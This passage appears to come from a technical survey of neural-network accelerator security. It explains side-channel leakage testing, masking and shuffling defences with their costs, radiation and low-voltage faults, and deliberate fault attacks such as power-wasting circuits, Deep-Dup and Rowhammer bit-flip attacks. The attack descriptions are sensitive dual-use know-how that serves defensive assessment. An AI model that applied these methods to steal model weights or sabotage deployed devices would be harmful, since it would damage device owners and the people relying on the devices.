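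Mikulec and colleagues replaced the *t*-test with the Anderson–Darling test, which sorts the readings from both groups into one list and checks whether the two groups are evenly mixed. It picks up differences in spread and shape as well as in the average. They set its threshold to give the same false-alarm rate as the *t*-test's threshold of 4.5, then tried both tests on a small network that randomised the order of its calculations as a defence. The Anderson–Darling test flagged moments that the *t*-test had passed. Using two of these moments, the researchers recovered a weight's exponent, which gives its rough size.

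Pearson's chi-squared test can also detect differences beyond the average, but the result depends on how the engineer sorts the readings into bins. A neural network trained to tell the two groups apart can find patterns spread over many points in time, but this method needs separate training data and more work.

Even a better test covers only the inputs, probe position and equipment the engineer used. An attacker with a smaller probe or a quieter amplifier might detect more leakage.

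A failed test shows that the signal depends on the data, because only the inputs differ between the two groups. It doesn't prove that an attacker could work backwards from the signal to the weights.

### Splitting a sum into random shares

The most thorough defence is masking. In the simplest version, the circuit splits each input into two shares: a fresh random number and the input minus that number. It processes the two shares separately and combines the results only at the end.

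The quantised neuron used earlier has inputs 6, 2 and 4, weights 5, −3 and 1, and a total of 28 before the bias. Suppose the circuit uses 8-bit arithmetic that wraps around, so that 255 + 1 gives 0:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Weighted sum | After wrapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 2 | 4 | 28 | 28 |
| Random share | 200 | 91 | 17 | 744 | 232 |
| Other share | 62 | 167 | 243 | 52 | 52 |

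Adding the two results gives 232 + 52 = 284, which wraps to 28, the right answer. The circuit then adds the bias to either share.

The weights are still in plain form. But an attacker using correlation power analysis has to predict the running total to test a guess at a weight, and that total now depends on random numbers that change with every picture.

Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu (2019) built what they describe in *MaskedNet* as the first accelerator with this kind of protection. They ran into a problem that ciphers don't have, because cipher arithmetic usually wraps around, while a neural network needs ordinary subtraction, which can give negative numbers. Subtracting a random number from a pixel's value gives a positive result 75% of the time if the value is in the upper half of its range and 25% of the time if it is in the lower half. The sign of the resulting share therefore reveals something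 about the pixel.

### Why activation functions cost more than sums

Addition and multiplication by a known weight work on each share separately, but an activation function such as ReLU does not. ReLU's output depends on whether the total is negative, which neither 232 nor 52 reveals on its own. Adding the two shares would give the sign, but it would also put the secret total on a wire.

Dubey and colleagues instead compute the sign one bit at a time, starting from the lowest bit and passing a carry upwards, as in addition by hand. Each step uses a small lookup table that masks its carry with a fresh random bit. The circuit's 19 steps delay each activation by 19 clock cycles, but a new activation can still start every cycle.

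The last layer has to compare class scores, and the same circuit can do this. If one score has shares *a*₁ and *a*₂ and another has shares *b*₁ and *b*₂, then the first score is at least as large when

(*a*₁ − *b*₂) + (*a*₂ − *b*₁) ≥ 0

This never adds the two shares of one score. Finding the largest score becomes another question about the sign of a masked sum.

Sums also work best with shares that add up to the value, while signs are easier to compute with Boolean shares, which give the value when XORed together. A design that uses both kinds has to convert between them after every layer without exposing the value, which takes extra circuits and random bits.

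### What masked accelerators cost

The published designs are hard to compare because each one reports different figures:

| Design | Area | Time or energy |
|---|---|---|
| MaskedNet, binarised network on an FPGA | 2.7 times the LUTs, 1.4 times the BRAMs | 2.3 times the clock cycles |
| BoMaNet, binarised network on an FPGA | 5.9 times the area | 3.5% more delay |
| ModuloNET, binarised network on an FPGA | 42.6% fewer LUTs than earlier masked designs | Similar delay to those designs |
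| Maji's chip, weights limited to powers of two | 64% more area | 5.5 times the energy |

MaskedNet saves area by sending the two shares through the same adders one after the other, which roughly doubles the time. It masks everything except the sign bit, which it protects with power-balancing logic. *BoMaNet* (2020), from the same group, masks the whole network with Boolean shares and takes far more area. The follow-up, *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (2021), used a faster adder to cut the combined area and delay from 5.4 to 4.7 times that of the unprotected design. A further change would have halved that figure, but it made the circuit leak.

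ModuloNET instead changes the network so that its arithmetic wraps around, which removes the sign problem. According to *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models* (2024), ModuloNET's designers found no first-order leak in up to a million traces.

The masked design in MaskedNet uses 55,508 LUTs, too many for the roadside camera's chip, which has about 53,200. If masking enlarged the camera's own network by the same factor, that network would need about 70,000.

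*Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip by Maji and colleagues that uses threshold implementation, a stricter form of Boolean masking. It splits each value into three shares, and each part of the circuit handles at most two of them, so even a brief unintended flicker in a gate can't combine all three. A single AND gate becomes nine ANDs, one for each pairing of a share of one input with a share of the other, plus six XORs to combine the results. The extra gates use more energy, and applying this method to ordinary multiply-and-add circuits raised energy use by a factor of 37.9.

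Maji's chip avoids most of that by allowing only weights that are powers of two. Multiplying by 4 then means shifting the bits two places left, which works on each share separately and needs no AND gates. The restriction barely affected accuracy on tasks such as detecting irregular heartbeats. For a battery-powered heart monitor, using 5.5 times the energy may still be a bigger obstacle than the extra area.

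Masked designs also need a steady supply of random numbers. Splitting one 784-pixel image into 8-bit shares takes 6,272 random bits, and later layers need more. When Dubey and colleagues turned off the random number generator, their attack worked with 200 traces. An attacker who can stop or predict the generator can therefore attack the device as if it had no masking.

The figure of 200 traces, which others have quoted as the number needed to attack this accelerator, also understates the effort involved. When the researchers guessed four weights at a time from the unprotected adders, they needed about 45,000 traces.

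### What masking stops and what it doesn't

With the generator on, the same first-order attacks, which use the average signal, failed on MaskedNet with 100,000 traces. A second-order attack, which uses the signal's variation around its average, succeeded with about 3,700 traces.

A *t*-test that compares average power can miss leakage from a masked circuit, as a single masked bit shows. If the secret bit is 0, its two Boolean shares are equally likely to be 0 and 0 or 1 and 1. If the secret is 1, they are equally likely to be 0 and 1 or 1 and 0. Suppose the circuit handles both shares at once and the power reading equals the number of 1s. A secret of 0 then gives a reading of 0 or 2, and a secret of 1 always gives 1. Both average 1, so the *t*-test detects no difference. But if the attacker subtracts the average from each reading and squares the result, a secret of 0 always gives 1 and a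 secret of 1 always gives 0.

Using more shares makes this harder but increases masking's overhead. *Double Strike* (2026) describes that increase as quadratic, which fits the AND gate counts of four for two shares, nine for three and sixteen for four.

The 3,700-trace result came from a low-noise research board, and the researchers expect every attack to need more traces in real conditions. Lee and colleagues caution that most masked accelerators so far are small FPGA designs, whose overheads may not carry over to larger networks. Converting between kinds of share at every layer could make masking impractical for those networks.

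### Shuffling the order of operations

Hiding methods make the secret values harder to find in the trace without changing the values themselves. The method that needs the least overhead is shuffling, which does the same calculations in a random order. The neuron's products, 30, −6 and 4, add up to 28 in any order, but the order changes the running totals along the way.

The benefit depends on how the attacker responds. If a calculation is equally likely to happen at any of 16 moments, an attacker who watches only one moment catches it in one trace out of 16 on average, so the correlation falls by a factor of 16. The number of traces needed grows by the square of that factor, or 256. An attack that needed 280,000 traces would then need about 72 million, which would take ten hours to record at the camera's full speed.

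A better attacker adds up the readings from all 16 moments. The sum always includes the reading for the right calculation, along with noise from the other 15. The correlation then falls only by a factor of √16 = 4, so the attack needs 16 times as many traces rather than 256 times as many, and takes 37 minutes.

Shuffling also requires a layer that performs many steps in sequence, as a heavily folded layer does, because a layer that does all its multiplications at once has no order to change. Lee and colleagues describe a design that also assigns multiplications to processing elements at random, to confuse an attacker whose probe can pick out one part of the chip. The random order must itself stay secret, so researchers have had to protect the circuit that generates it.

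MACPruning, a 2025 defence, also blurs the timing. It randomly drops less important input pixels and the calculations that use them, so that the traces no longer line up. *Double Strike* presents an attack that breaks this defence. *PermuteV* (2025) builds protection into a processor core for edge inference, so it doesn't help an owner whose accelerator is already in FPGA fabric.

### Noise, clock variation and smoother power use

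A circuit that switches at random adds noise to the signal. When the correlation is already small, doubling the noise halves the correlation, so the attacker needs four times as many traces. The extra switching uses energy on every inference, while the attacker only has to record for longer. Noise is less effective against someone trying to recover a picture from a fixed camera, because averaging 100 recordings of an unchanging scene cuts random noise to a tenth.

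Varying the clock speed or inserting random delays moves each calculation to a different place in each trace. Attackers respond by picking a recognisable feature, such as the start of a layer, sliding each trace until that feature lines up, and repeating this for shorter sections. Kurian and colleagues had to realign traces even from an undefended Google Edge TPU, because Linux and memory traffic kept changing its timing. Delays inserted every few calculations are harder to undo than one delay at the start, but they slow the device more.

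Timing can also reveal which activation function a network uses. *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models* describes a method that hides this on a microcontroller. Its overhead is low, at 2.8% to 11% for one large layer, because it protects so little.

The remaining approach keeps power use constant. Dual-rail logic computes every bit alongside its opposite and resets both wires to 0 before each step, so exactly one of the two switches whatever the data. This at least doubles the affected logic, and the two wires are never perfectly matched. Dubey and colleagues used it for MaskedNet's sign bit and could still tell positive from negative after 40,000 traces. The random-placement design that Lee and colleagues describe estimates its processing elements' power use and adds enough to keep the total steady. Lee and colleagues put the overhead of many such defences at around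 twice the area and power or more, which is no lower than masking's.

### Interchangeable weights on an unmodified chip

All these methods need changes to the circuit or the instructions, which can't be made on a finished chip like the Edge TPU. *No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian et al., first posted June 2025 and since revised) describes a method that changes the model instead. The model's owner trains several versions of each layer's weights, and the device randomly picks one version of each layer for every inference.

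For this to work, any combination of versions has to give good answers. During training, the software picks a random version of each layer for every batch of examples and updates only those. An extra term in the training goal penalizes versions with similar weights, because near-identical weights would leak in near-identical ways.

The Edge TPU can't choose between versions because it has no "if" instruction. For a fully connected layer, the model multiplies each version by 0 or 1 and adds up the results, which leaves only the chosen weights. The compiler requires fixed weights in convolutional layers, so for those the chip runs every version in random order and keeps one result. Much of the added time comes from computation whose results are discarded.

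| Network | Versions | Accuracy | Time per inference | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit network | 2 | 96.6% → 97.2% | 2.2 → 7.5 ms | 0.49 → 1.11 MB |
| Small digit network | 8 | 96.6% → 96.1% | 2.2 → 11.3 ms | 0.49 → 2.10 MB |
| CIFAR-10 network | 2 | 72.4% → 71.9% | 2.2 → 5.7 ms | 1.13 → 2.33 MB |
| EfficientNet, first two layers only | 3 | 87.4% → 87.1% | 19.5 → 62.0 ms | 5.46 → 5.69 MB |

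The method hardly changes accuracy, but the delay could make it impractical. Protecting only two layers of EfficientNet cuts its speed from 51 images per second to 16, too slow for a camera that records 30 frames per second.

The reduction in leakage is real but modest. In the two-version digit network, the second layer's peak *t*-score fell from 312 to 101, using 100,000 traces. The score grows with the square root of the number of traces, so an attacker can make up the difference by collecting about 9.5 times as many traces. Even the protected layer would cross the 4.5 threshold after roughly 200 traces.

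Adding more versions doesn't help much. Kurian and colleagues give a formula that predicts the score for *V* versions from two measurements, the unprotected score *t*₁ and the two-version score *t*₂. If the versions stay equally far apart, it simplifies to

*t* ≤ *t*₁ / √(1 + 2 × (*V* − 1)/*V* × [(*t*₁/*t*₂)² − 1])

With *t*₁ = 312 and *t*₂ = 101, eight versions give a score of 78, and no number of versions brings it below 73. In practice, the versions also get closer together as more are added, which offsets some of the gain.

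Pushing the versions further apart works better. With eight versions and a much stronger push, most of the second layer's scores fell below 4.5, though the peak stayed slightly above it. That test used only 20,000 traces, and a score of 4.5 would become about 10 at the 100,000 traces used for the other results.

The method generally works least well on the first layer. In the two-version digit network, that layer's score fell only from 155 to 152, and in the CIFAR-10 network it fell by 10%, compared with 48% to 93% in later layers. With the strongest setting it still reached 42. EfficientNet was an exception, as its first-layer score fell by 71%. Kurian and colleagues explain that the first layer handles the input directly, and their method protects weights, not inputs. A high score in that layer may therefore indicate a risk to the privacy of the pictures more than to the safety of the weights.

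The researchers judged the defence mainly by its *t*-scores, which don't measure how much harder it makes an actual theft. Any combination of layer versions works, so a thief needs only one complete version of each layer, provided they can avoid mixing weights from different versions of the same layer.

### A defence that cost its owner more than the attacker

Etim and colleagues developed an attack that identifies a picture's subject from the number of 1s in each pixel's binary value. They also tested a defence that uses a fixed table to replace every pixel value with one that has a different number of 1s, and reported that it failed. The new value could differ from the original by at most 30, 60 or 90 brightness levels.

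The table's replacements were inefficient because they favoured the largest change in brightness for each change in the count. Every pixel's count changed by just one, while its brightness changed by nearly the full budget. For example, the rule for a budget of 30 replaces 128 with 144, which changes the brightness by 16 levels and the count by one. Replacing 128 with 127 would have changed the brightness by one level and the count by six.

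The owner's network depends on brightness and the attacker's on the counts, so the owner came off worse. These are the results for VGG-19, an older image network, on 50,000 photographs in software:

| Budget | Owner's accuracy | Attacker's accuracy | Attacker's accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 72.4% | 63.6% | |
| 30 | 28.5% | 60.6% | 57.4% |
| 60 | 2.9% | 60.4% | 57.2% |
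| 90 | 2.4% | 52.9% | 54.7% |

Newer networks performed better but showed the same pattern. At a budget of 90, the owner's accuracy with ConvNeXt fell from 84.1% to 49.8%, while an attacker using the same type of network still reached 66.6%.

The table is fixed and public, so an attacker can apply it to their own training pictures and retrain. At a budget of 90, retraining recovered some of the lost accuracy for all five attacking networks, in one case raising it from 45.5% to 56.5%. At smaller budgets, retraining helped some networks and slightly hurt others, but the defence had so little effect there that the attacker could keep the original model.

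The defence looked promising on a handful of selected pictures, where it stopped several of the original attacking networks from naming the subject. The researchers found its weakness only when they tested it on the full set of photographs against an attacker who knew about the table. They suggest that a working version would need to change at random or depend on the picture. A table that favours changes in the count over changes in brightness would harm the owner less, but they haven't tested one, and an attacker could still retrain against any fixed table.

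## Testing how the device fails under accidental and deliberate faults

Masking and shuffling protect against an attacker who only measures the device, but not against one who makes it compute incorrectly. A stray neutron or a weak power supply can also cause such errors by accident. For the roadside camera, an engineer needs to know how often accidental faults will cause a wrong answer and how few deliberate faults would make the network useless.

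### Where a flipped bit does its damage

An 8-bit weight of 3 is 00000011 in binary. The top bit stands for −128, so flipping it gives 10000011, which is −128 + 3 = −125. Flipping the lowest bit instead gives 2. If the weight's input is 6, the product changes from 18 to −750 in the first case and to 12 in the second. A binarised weight has only one bit, so a flip changes it from +1 to −1 or back and moves the neuron's sum by just 2.

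A binarised network contains some numbers wider than one bit, such as the thresholds in a FINN design. A layer that adds up 1,152 products can count between 0 and 1,152 matching bits, so its thresholds need 11 bits. If a threshold is 600, flipping its top bit adds 1,024, making it 1,624. The count can never reach 1,624, so the neuron gives the same output for every picture.

A corrupted activation usually affects only one image, because the next image overwrites it, whereas a corrupted weight affects every image until the device reloads it. A DPU reloads its weights constantly, but the camera reloads them only when it restarts.

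The FPGA's configuration memory defines the circuit. A flipped bit there might change one of the 64 entries in a lookup table, which matters only for one combination of inputs, or it might disconnect a wire, which matters all the time. The circuit stays wrong until something rewrites the bit. Many configuration bits control parts of the chip that a design doesn't use. In the DPU design that Agiakatsikas, Foutris and colleagues tested in *Evaluation of Xilinx Deep Learning Processing Unit under Neutron Irradiation* (2022), 59 million of the 143 million configuration bits could affect how the circuit worked.

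Folding makes logic faults worse, as Meyers points out. If one circuit computes 16 neurons in turn, a wire stuck at 0 inside it can corrupt all 16.

### Radiation

Cosmic rays produce neutrons in the atmosphere, and some reach the ground. A neutron that hits a chip can release enough charge to flip a stored bit without damaging the cell. Engineers call this a soft error. These errors are too rare to study at their natural rate, so researchers put the chip in a neutron beam.

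Agiakatsikas and colleagues ran ResNet-50 on a DPU for about three hours in a beam more than a billion times as intense as the natural background. Of the 5,896 classifications, 2,964 had exactly the right output, 2,886 had changed scores but the same chosen class, and 46 (0.78%) had the wrong class.

To turn this into a rate for a device in service, divide the number of failures by the number of neutrons that passed through each square centimetre. The result is called the cross-section, and here it is 8.29 × 10⁻¹⁰ cm². The usual reference figure for sea level is about 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour, so the expected rate is

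8.29 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 13 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour

That is one failure per device about every 10,600 years, or one every 21 years across 500 devices. The computer running the beam test restarted the board after each wrong classification, but in the field the same fault could go unnoticed and keep producing wrong answers for months.

The camera needs a separate estimate because it keeps its weights on the chip. *Trikarenos* (2024), a neutron test of a fault-tolerant processor chip, gives a cross-section of 1.08 × 10⁻¹⁴ cm² per bit of memory. The figures below are rough because that chip and the camera's Zynq-7020 have different memory cells, though both have 28-nanometre circuits.

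| Memory in the camera | Bits | Time between flips in one camera | Flips per year in 500 cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary weights | 1.5 million | About 540 years | About 1 |
| Whole bitstream | 32 million | About 25 years | About 20 |

Most of those flips would do no harm. The DPU test produced an estimated 0.69 upsets per classification in the memory the DPU used, or about 4,000 in total, and these led to 46 wrong classes. But a camera that keeps a flipped bit for months runs far more pictures through the damaged circuit than the beam test did, so a larger share of its flips could eventually cause errors. The nightly restart suggested earlier to limit hidden counters also clears these flips, because the camera reloads its bitstream.

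Some FPGAs store their configuration in flash cells, which neutrons rarely disturb. *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) describes a neutron-beam test of such an FPGA running a spiking neural network, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses. The researchers programmed the chip once and never had to reload its configuration during the test, though its working memory could still suffer soft errors.

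### NASA's tests of a commercial accelerator

Conditions in space are much harsher. NASA (2024) tested EdgeCortix's SAKURA-I accelerator with high-energy protons, and later with heavy ions. Roffe, Stansberry and colleagues (2025) repeated the heavy-ion test on its successor, SAKURA-II, a fixed chip rated at 8 W (*EdgeCortix SAKURA-II Machine-Learning Accelerator SEE Heavy Ion Test Report*). EdgeCortix employees co-wrote the 2025 report.

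The ions caused no permanent damage to the SAKURA-II and no latch-up, a short circuit inside a chip that can destroy it. Most of the events that ended a run were hangs or lost connections that needed a restart. Many of the other errors were small changes in the scores that disappeared at the next inference, probably because the chip fetched fresh data from external memory, which was outside the beam. The test therefore didn't cover errors in that memory.

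The model sometimes kept giving wrong answers until someone restarted the system. In a few cases it missed every object in the picture and reported others that weren't there. A watchdog timer, which restarts a device that stops responding, wouldn't catch these errors because the device is still responding.

Roffe and colleagues calculated an average of about 0.94 hangs in seven years in low Earth orbit and 0.75 in five years in geostationary orbit. They recommend checking the chip's operation at least weekly in the lower orbit and daily in the higher one. With only 21 runs for ResNet-50 and 19 for an object detector, the tests give a rough estimate of how much radiation it takes to cause a persistent error. The hang rate is more convincing because it was almost identical to the SAKURA-I's.

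### Low voltage, heat and ageing

Digital logic has to finish each step before the next clock tick, which at 100 MHz gives it 10 nanoseconds. If the slowest path in a circuit takes 9.2 ns, a disturbance that slows the logic by 5% raises this to 9.66 ns, and the circuit still works correctly. A 10% slowdown raises it to 10.12 ns, and the flip-flop at the end of the path may store the wrong value.

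Lowering the supply voltage saves power but slows the logic. Salami, Onural and colleagues (2020), in *An Experimental Study of Reduced-Voltage Operation in Modern FPGAs for Neural Network*, measured how far the voltage could drop below the normal 850 millivolts on three ZCU102 boards running five image networks on DPUs. On average, the networks lost no accuracy down to 570 millivolts, and the boards stopped responding at 540. Running at 570 millivolts instead of the normal voltage raised operations per watt by a factor of 2.6.

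The gap between correct operation and a crash was only 30 millivolts on average, and the lowest safe voltage varied by 31 millivolts across three supposedly identical boards. A setting that works on one board could crash another, so an operator who lowers the voltage to save power has to test every board or leave a generous margin.

Inside that gap, networks tended to lose accuracy sooner if they were larger, used fewer bits per weight, or had unneeded weights removed. Designers use the last two techniques to fit networks on small chips.

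Lowering the clock speed prevented the losses. The boards gave correct results at 560 millivolts when the clock was lowered from 333 MHz to 250 MHz, and at 540 millivolts when it was lowered to 200 MHz. The camera could use this as a defence because its accelerator is busy only 1.5% of the time. Halving its clock to 50 MHz would double the time available for each step and still allow about 1,000 pictures per second. This defence needs no extra logic, but a slower clock can make power traces easier to read and wouldn't repair a flipped bit in memory.

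*Exceeding Conservative Limits* (2020) reports that lowering only the BRAM voltage on a VC707 board, which has an older 7-series chip, flipped bits in the stored weights and reduced accuracy on handwritten digits by more than 3%. The camera's chip is from the same generation and also keeps its weights in BRAM.

Heat can increase or reduce errors, depending on the voltage. Salami and colleagues found that warmer boards made fewer errors at very low voltage, because modern transistors can switch faster when warm at that voltage. At normal voltage, heat usually slows a chip down. They tested only from 34°C to 52°C, and a sealed box on a pole may get hotter than that in summer. An engineer should test the camera at both ends of its temperature range.

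Transistors also slow down over years of use, which reduces the timing margin. A circuit that barely meets its timing when new could start to fail before the camera's ten years are over.

### What an attacker needs in order to cause faults

The same weaknesses allow deliberate attacks. The first three columns below draw mainly on the review by Lee and colleagues, and the last applies them to the camera.

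| Method | Access needed | What goes wrong | Effect on the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock glitch | The clock signal, or software that controls it | Logic finishes too late | Possible for a thief, or for malware that can change the clock |
| Voltage glitch | The power supply, or software that controls it | Logic finishes too late | Possible for a thief |
| Electromagnetic pulse or laser | Close contact, often with an opened chip | Bits flip in a chosen area | A laboratory attack |
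| Power-hungry circuit | Space in the same fabric | Logic finishes too late at a chosen moment | Needs a hostile circuit block |
| Rowhammer | A program on the same machine | Bits flip in DRAM | Could change pictures and results, not weights |
| Tampering with the memory wires | A device connected to the board | Data changes on its way to the chip | Could change pictures and results, not weights |

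Some boards let software set the supply voltage. The ZCU102, for example, has 26 adjustable supplies on a control bus, which Salami and colleagues used through an adapter. An assessor should check whether any program on the finished device can reach the voltage controls, because malware could lower the voltage just enough to cause errors without crashing the device.

In *DeepStrike*, Luo, Gongye and colleagues (2021) list early attacks on neural networks that aimed a laser at a microcontroller, shortened clock ticks on an FPGA, or wrote opposite values to both ports of a memory cell at once. They criticise much of this work for assuming that the attacker knows the model and how it is built.

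### Power-hungry circuits in the same fabric

DeepStrike works without access to the model or its inputs and outputs. The attacker's circuit shares only a power supply with the accelerator. It uses a time-to-digital converter (TDC) to detect when the network starts and which layer is running, then briefly draws a large current. This lowers the supply voltage, so the accelerator's logic finishes too late.

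Luo and colleagues tested this on a PYNQ-Z1 with a small digit-recognition network that was normally 96.17% accurate. The power-wasting circuit used 15% of the chip's logic slices, and each strike lasted 10 nanoseconds. The second convolutional layer was the most sensitive, and 4,500 strikes on it reduced accuracy by 14%. Strikes at random times reduced accuracy much less.

When the dedicated multiplier blocks failed, they delivered either the previous answer, because the new one wasn't ready, or a value with no obvious pattern. Designers often run these blocks at twice the speed of the surrounding logic, which leaves less time to spare. The DPU in the neutron test, for example, ran its multipliers at 650 MHz and the rest of its logic at 325 MHz. The camera's binarised layers mostly count bits in lookup tables, so they don't have this weakness, but nobody has shown that they would resist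 the attack.

A loss of 14% after thousands of strikes is only a nuisance, and the attack still requires a hostile circuit on the chip. The circuit passed the tool's standard rule check because each of its loops contained a latch, which can also hide a ring oscillator. An owner searching a netlist should therefore look for large numbers of identical loops of this kind. Even that may not be enough, because Meyers's list of publications includes *PWNN* (2026), in which the circuit that wastes power is itself a neural network, and a purchased accelerator of that kind would look like any other.

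Deep-Dup (Rakin, Luo and colleagues, 2020) uses the same kind of voltage dip to corrupt weights as they move from DRAM to the chip. If a transfer is late, the accelerator stores the previous group of weights again. For example, if the weights 5, −3 and 1 arrive one by one and the second transfer fails, the accelerator stores 5, 5 and 1. For inputs of 6, 2 and 4, its weighted sum is then 30 + 10 + 4 = 44 instead of 30 − 6 + 4 = 28. The attacker searches in advance for the transfers whose corruption does the most harm.

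Deep-Dup disturbs weights as they are loaded. A checksum on the copy in DRAM wouldn't detect this, because that copy is still correct. A DPU loads weights for every picture, but the camera doesn't load any while it runs, so Deep-Dup would have nothing to disturb there.

### Why chosen flips do more harm than random ones

In 2019, Rakin, He and Fan published the first well-known bit-flip attack on quantised networks. They reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet from 69.8% to 0.1% by flipping 13 of its 93 million weight bits. Flipping 100 bits at random lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

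Part of the difference between random and deliberate faults comes from which bit flips. In an 8-bit weight, which has 256 possible values, half of all random flips move the value by 8 steps or fewer. An attacker can flip the top bit every time, which moves the value by 128.

The rest comes from choosing the weight. Training software can calculate a gradient, which shows how quickly the network's error grows as a given weight changes. For a small change, roughly,

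increase in error ≈ gradient × change in the weight

An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate how much harm flipping each candidate bit would do, flip the most harmful one, and repeat the calculation on the damaged network, so that each flip adds to the damage from the one before. Random flips do less damage because they are spread over millions of weights that hardly matter, and their effects partly cancel out.

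Later researchers carried out such attacks on real machines with Rowhammer, in which a program reads certain rows of DRAM so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. DeepHammer (2020) is the best-known example. These attacks are difficult in practice because only a few cells in a memory chip are weak enough to flip, and the attacker needs one in the right place.

*Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker who doesn't know a network's parameters can still do damage by flipping bits in its high-precision numbers. Networks with 8-bit weights usually store their biases as 32-bit numbers. Flipping one of a bias's high bits changes it so much that every output in that channel goes to its limit, whatever the input image. In ResNet-18, flipping one random bit in a high-precision number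 such as a bias reduced accuracy by a median of 75 points, while the median loss for a flip in an 8-bit weight was zero. The 8-bit weights make up at least 90% of a network's stored bits, so purely random flips usually hit them and look harmless.

Their attack, CoarseHammer, accepts a flip anywhere in these wide numbers, so it needs the network's structure but not its weights. Suppose the attacker has searched 1 GiB of memory in which one bit in 100 million can flip, which is a very resistant chip. That gives about 86 weak bits. A memory page holds 32,768 bits, so the chance that a weak bit sits at the one required position in a page is

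86 / 32,768 ≈ 0.0026

The chance rises to at least 95% if any bit of any bias is enough. In simulations of memory this resistant, CoarseHammer reduced networks' accuracy to the level of random guessing in up to 84% of runs, while three earlier attacks never succeeded.

Abumandour and colleagues also demonstrated the attack on an Intel desktop computer with up-to-date software and memory that had built-in Rowhammer protection, reducing ResNet-50's accuracy from 96% to 21%. They didn't test an FPGA board, but a DPU system keeps its model in ordinary DRAM, so its owner should find out how many bits wide the stored biases are and whether untrusted programs can run on the processor cores. The camera's nearest equivalents to these biases are its thresholds, which are stored on the chip, where Rowhammer can't reach them.

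### Running a fault-injection campaign

In a fault-injection campaign, engineers cause faults on purpose and count how many lead to a failure. Time at a radiation beam is expensive, so they usually flip bits through software or a special circuit instead. For the configuration memory, Xilinx supplies a block called the Soft Error Mitigation controller, which Agiakatsikas and colleagues used to check their set-up before their beam test.

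1. Record the device's answers to a fixed set of pictures with no faults.
2. Divide the bits into groups, such as weights, thresholds, activations and configuration.
3. Choose a bit at random from one group, flip it, and run the pictures again.
4. Compare each answer with the one recorded earlier, and note any hang.
5. Restore the bit, confirm that the answers are back to normal, and repeat with another bit.

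The number of flips depends on how precise the result has to be. If *p* is the share of flips that cause a failure, *E* the acceptable error and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, then

*n* = *z*² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *E*²

The engineer doesn't know *p* yet, so the safe choice is 0.5, which gives the largest *n*. For an error of one percentage point, *n* = 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.0001, or about 9,600 flips. The number of bits in the chip hardly matters as long as it is much larger than *n*. With 1,000 pictures per flip at the camera's full speed, the inference would take 80 minutes, plus the time needed to flip and restore the bits.

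Suppose 96 of the 9,600 flips cause a failure. The failure rate is 1%, and the 95% confidence interval is

1% ± 1.96 × √(0.01 × 0.99 / 9,600) = 1% ± 0.2%

Each flip counts as one sample, however many pictures the engineer runs on it, because those pictures all share the same fault. In the DPU beam test, the board didn't restart after harmless errors, so one lasting upset could alter the scores in many runs. The 2,886 runs with changed scores probably came from fewer separate faults, so the confidence interval reported for them is too narrow. The 46 wrong classifications each led to a restart, so they are closer to independent events. Their confidence interval is about 0.57% to 1.04% of runs.

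If a test of *n* injected faults produces no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. For example, 300 harmless bit flips can't rule out a failure rate of 1%.

Each group of bits should have its own sample and its own result, because a small group can be the most dangerous. If biases make up 0.2% of a model's bits, a random sample of 9,600 bits would include only about 19 bias bits, and the engineer could easily miss the weakness that CoarseHammer exploits.

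Testers also need to define failure before the test starts. In the beam test, half of all runs had some change in the output, 64 times as many as had a wrong class. Counting every changed output as a failure would greatly exaggerate the danger, and counting changed bits would exaggerate it even more. For the camera, a failure might mean that it reports a different class for at least one picture in 1,000, or that it stops responding. The operator may also want to count missed vehicles separately from false detections if they have different consequences.

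Random bit flips measure only the risk from accidental faults, because a network could easily tolerate 99% of them and still fail after a dozen chosen ones. To test for deliberate faults, the engineer should run a gradient search on a copy of the network and report the smallest number of flips that reduces accuracy to an unacceptable level.

### What each defence catches

No single defence covers all three of stored bits, calculations and the circuit itself. The last column is inferred from how each defence works, except for the range limits entry, which is based on a test result.

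| Defence | What it catches | Overhead | How an attacker could get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting code | One flipped bit per word, and usually a warning for two | 8 extra bits per 64 | Flip three bits in one word |
| Configuration scrubbing | Flipped bits in the circuit's configuration | 319 LUTs and 4 BRAMs in one DPU design | Disturb the calculation instead |
| Triplicated logic | Any fault in one of three copies | About three times the logic | Disturb the supply that all three share |
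| Weight checksum | Changes to stored weights | Reading all the weights at each check | Make changes that cancel out, or strike between checks |
| Range limits | Activations too large to be normal | One or two comparisons per value | Stay within the limits |
| Voltage monitor | Voltage dips and widespread faults | 4% of a small FPGA's LUTs with four sensors | Change only a few bits |

**Error-correcting codes** store extra bits that show which bit in a word has changed. In the DPU beam test, neutrons caused nearly 400 upsets in the processor's cache memory. Linux never crashed, because some caches corrected the errors and others detected them and reloaded the data. Xilinx's BRAMs can correct errors too, but only when the design reads them 64 bits at a time, which may not suit how FINN arranges its weights.

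**Scrubbing** means continually reading the configuration memory and rewriting any bit that has changed. At 32 bits per clock cycle and 100 MHz, reading the camera's 32 million bits would take about 10 milliseconds, so a pass could finish between two frames. The figures in the table come from Agiakatsikas and colleagues, who measured how much Xilinx's controller added to their design. They switched the controller off during the beam test, so the test doesn't show how well it works.

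Scrubbing doesn't cover the data in BRAM, because working memory is supposed to change, so the camera's BRAM weights would need another form of protection. The scrubbing controller can also flip configuration bits on command. This is useful in a fault-injection campaign but dangerous in a finished product, where the owner should disable it. AMD has described an optical attack on the bus that checks the configuration, and continuous reading might make that attack easier.

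**Triplication** runs three copies of a circuit and takes the majority answer. If each copy is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. When *p* is 1%, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. *Trikarenos* uses three processor cores that check one another this way. Its figures imply that the cores disagreed about 18 times in the beam and that the chip recovered each time.

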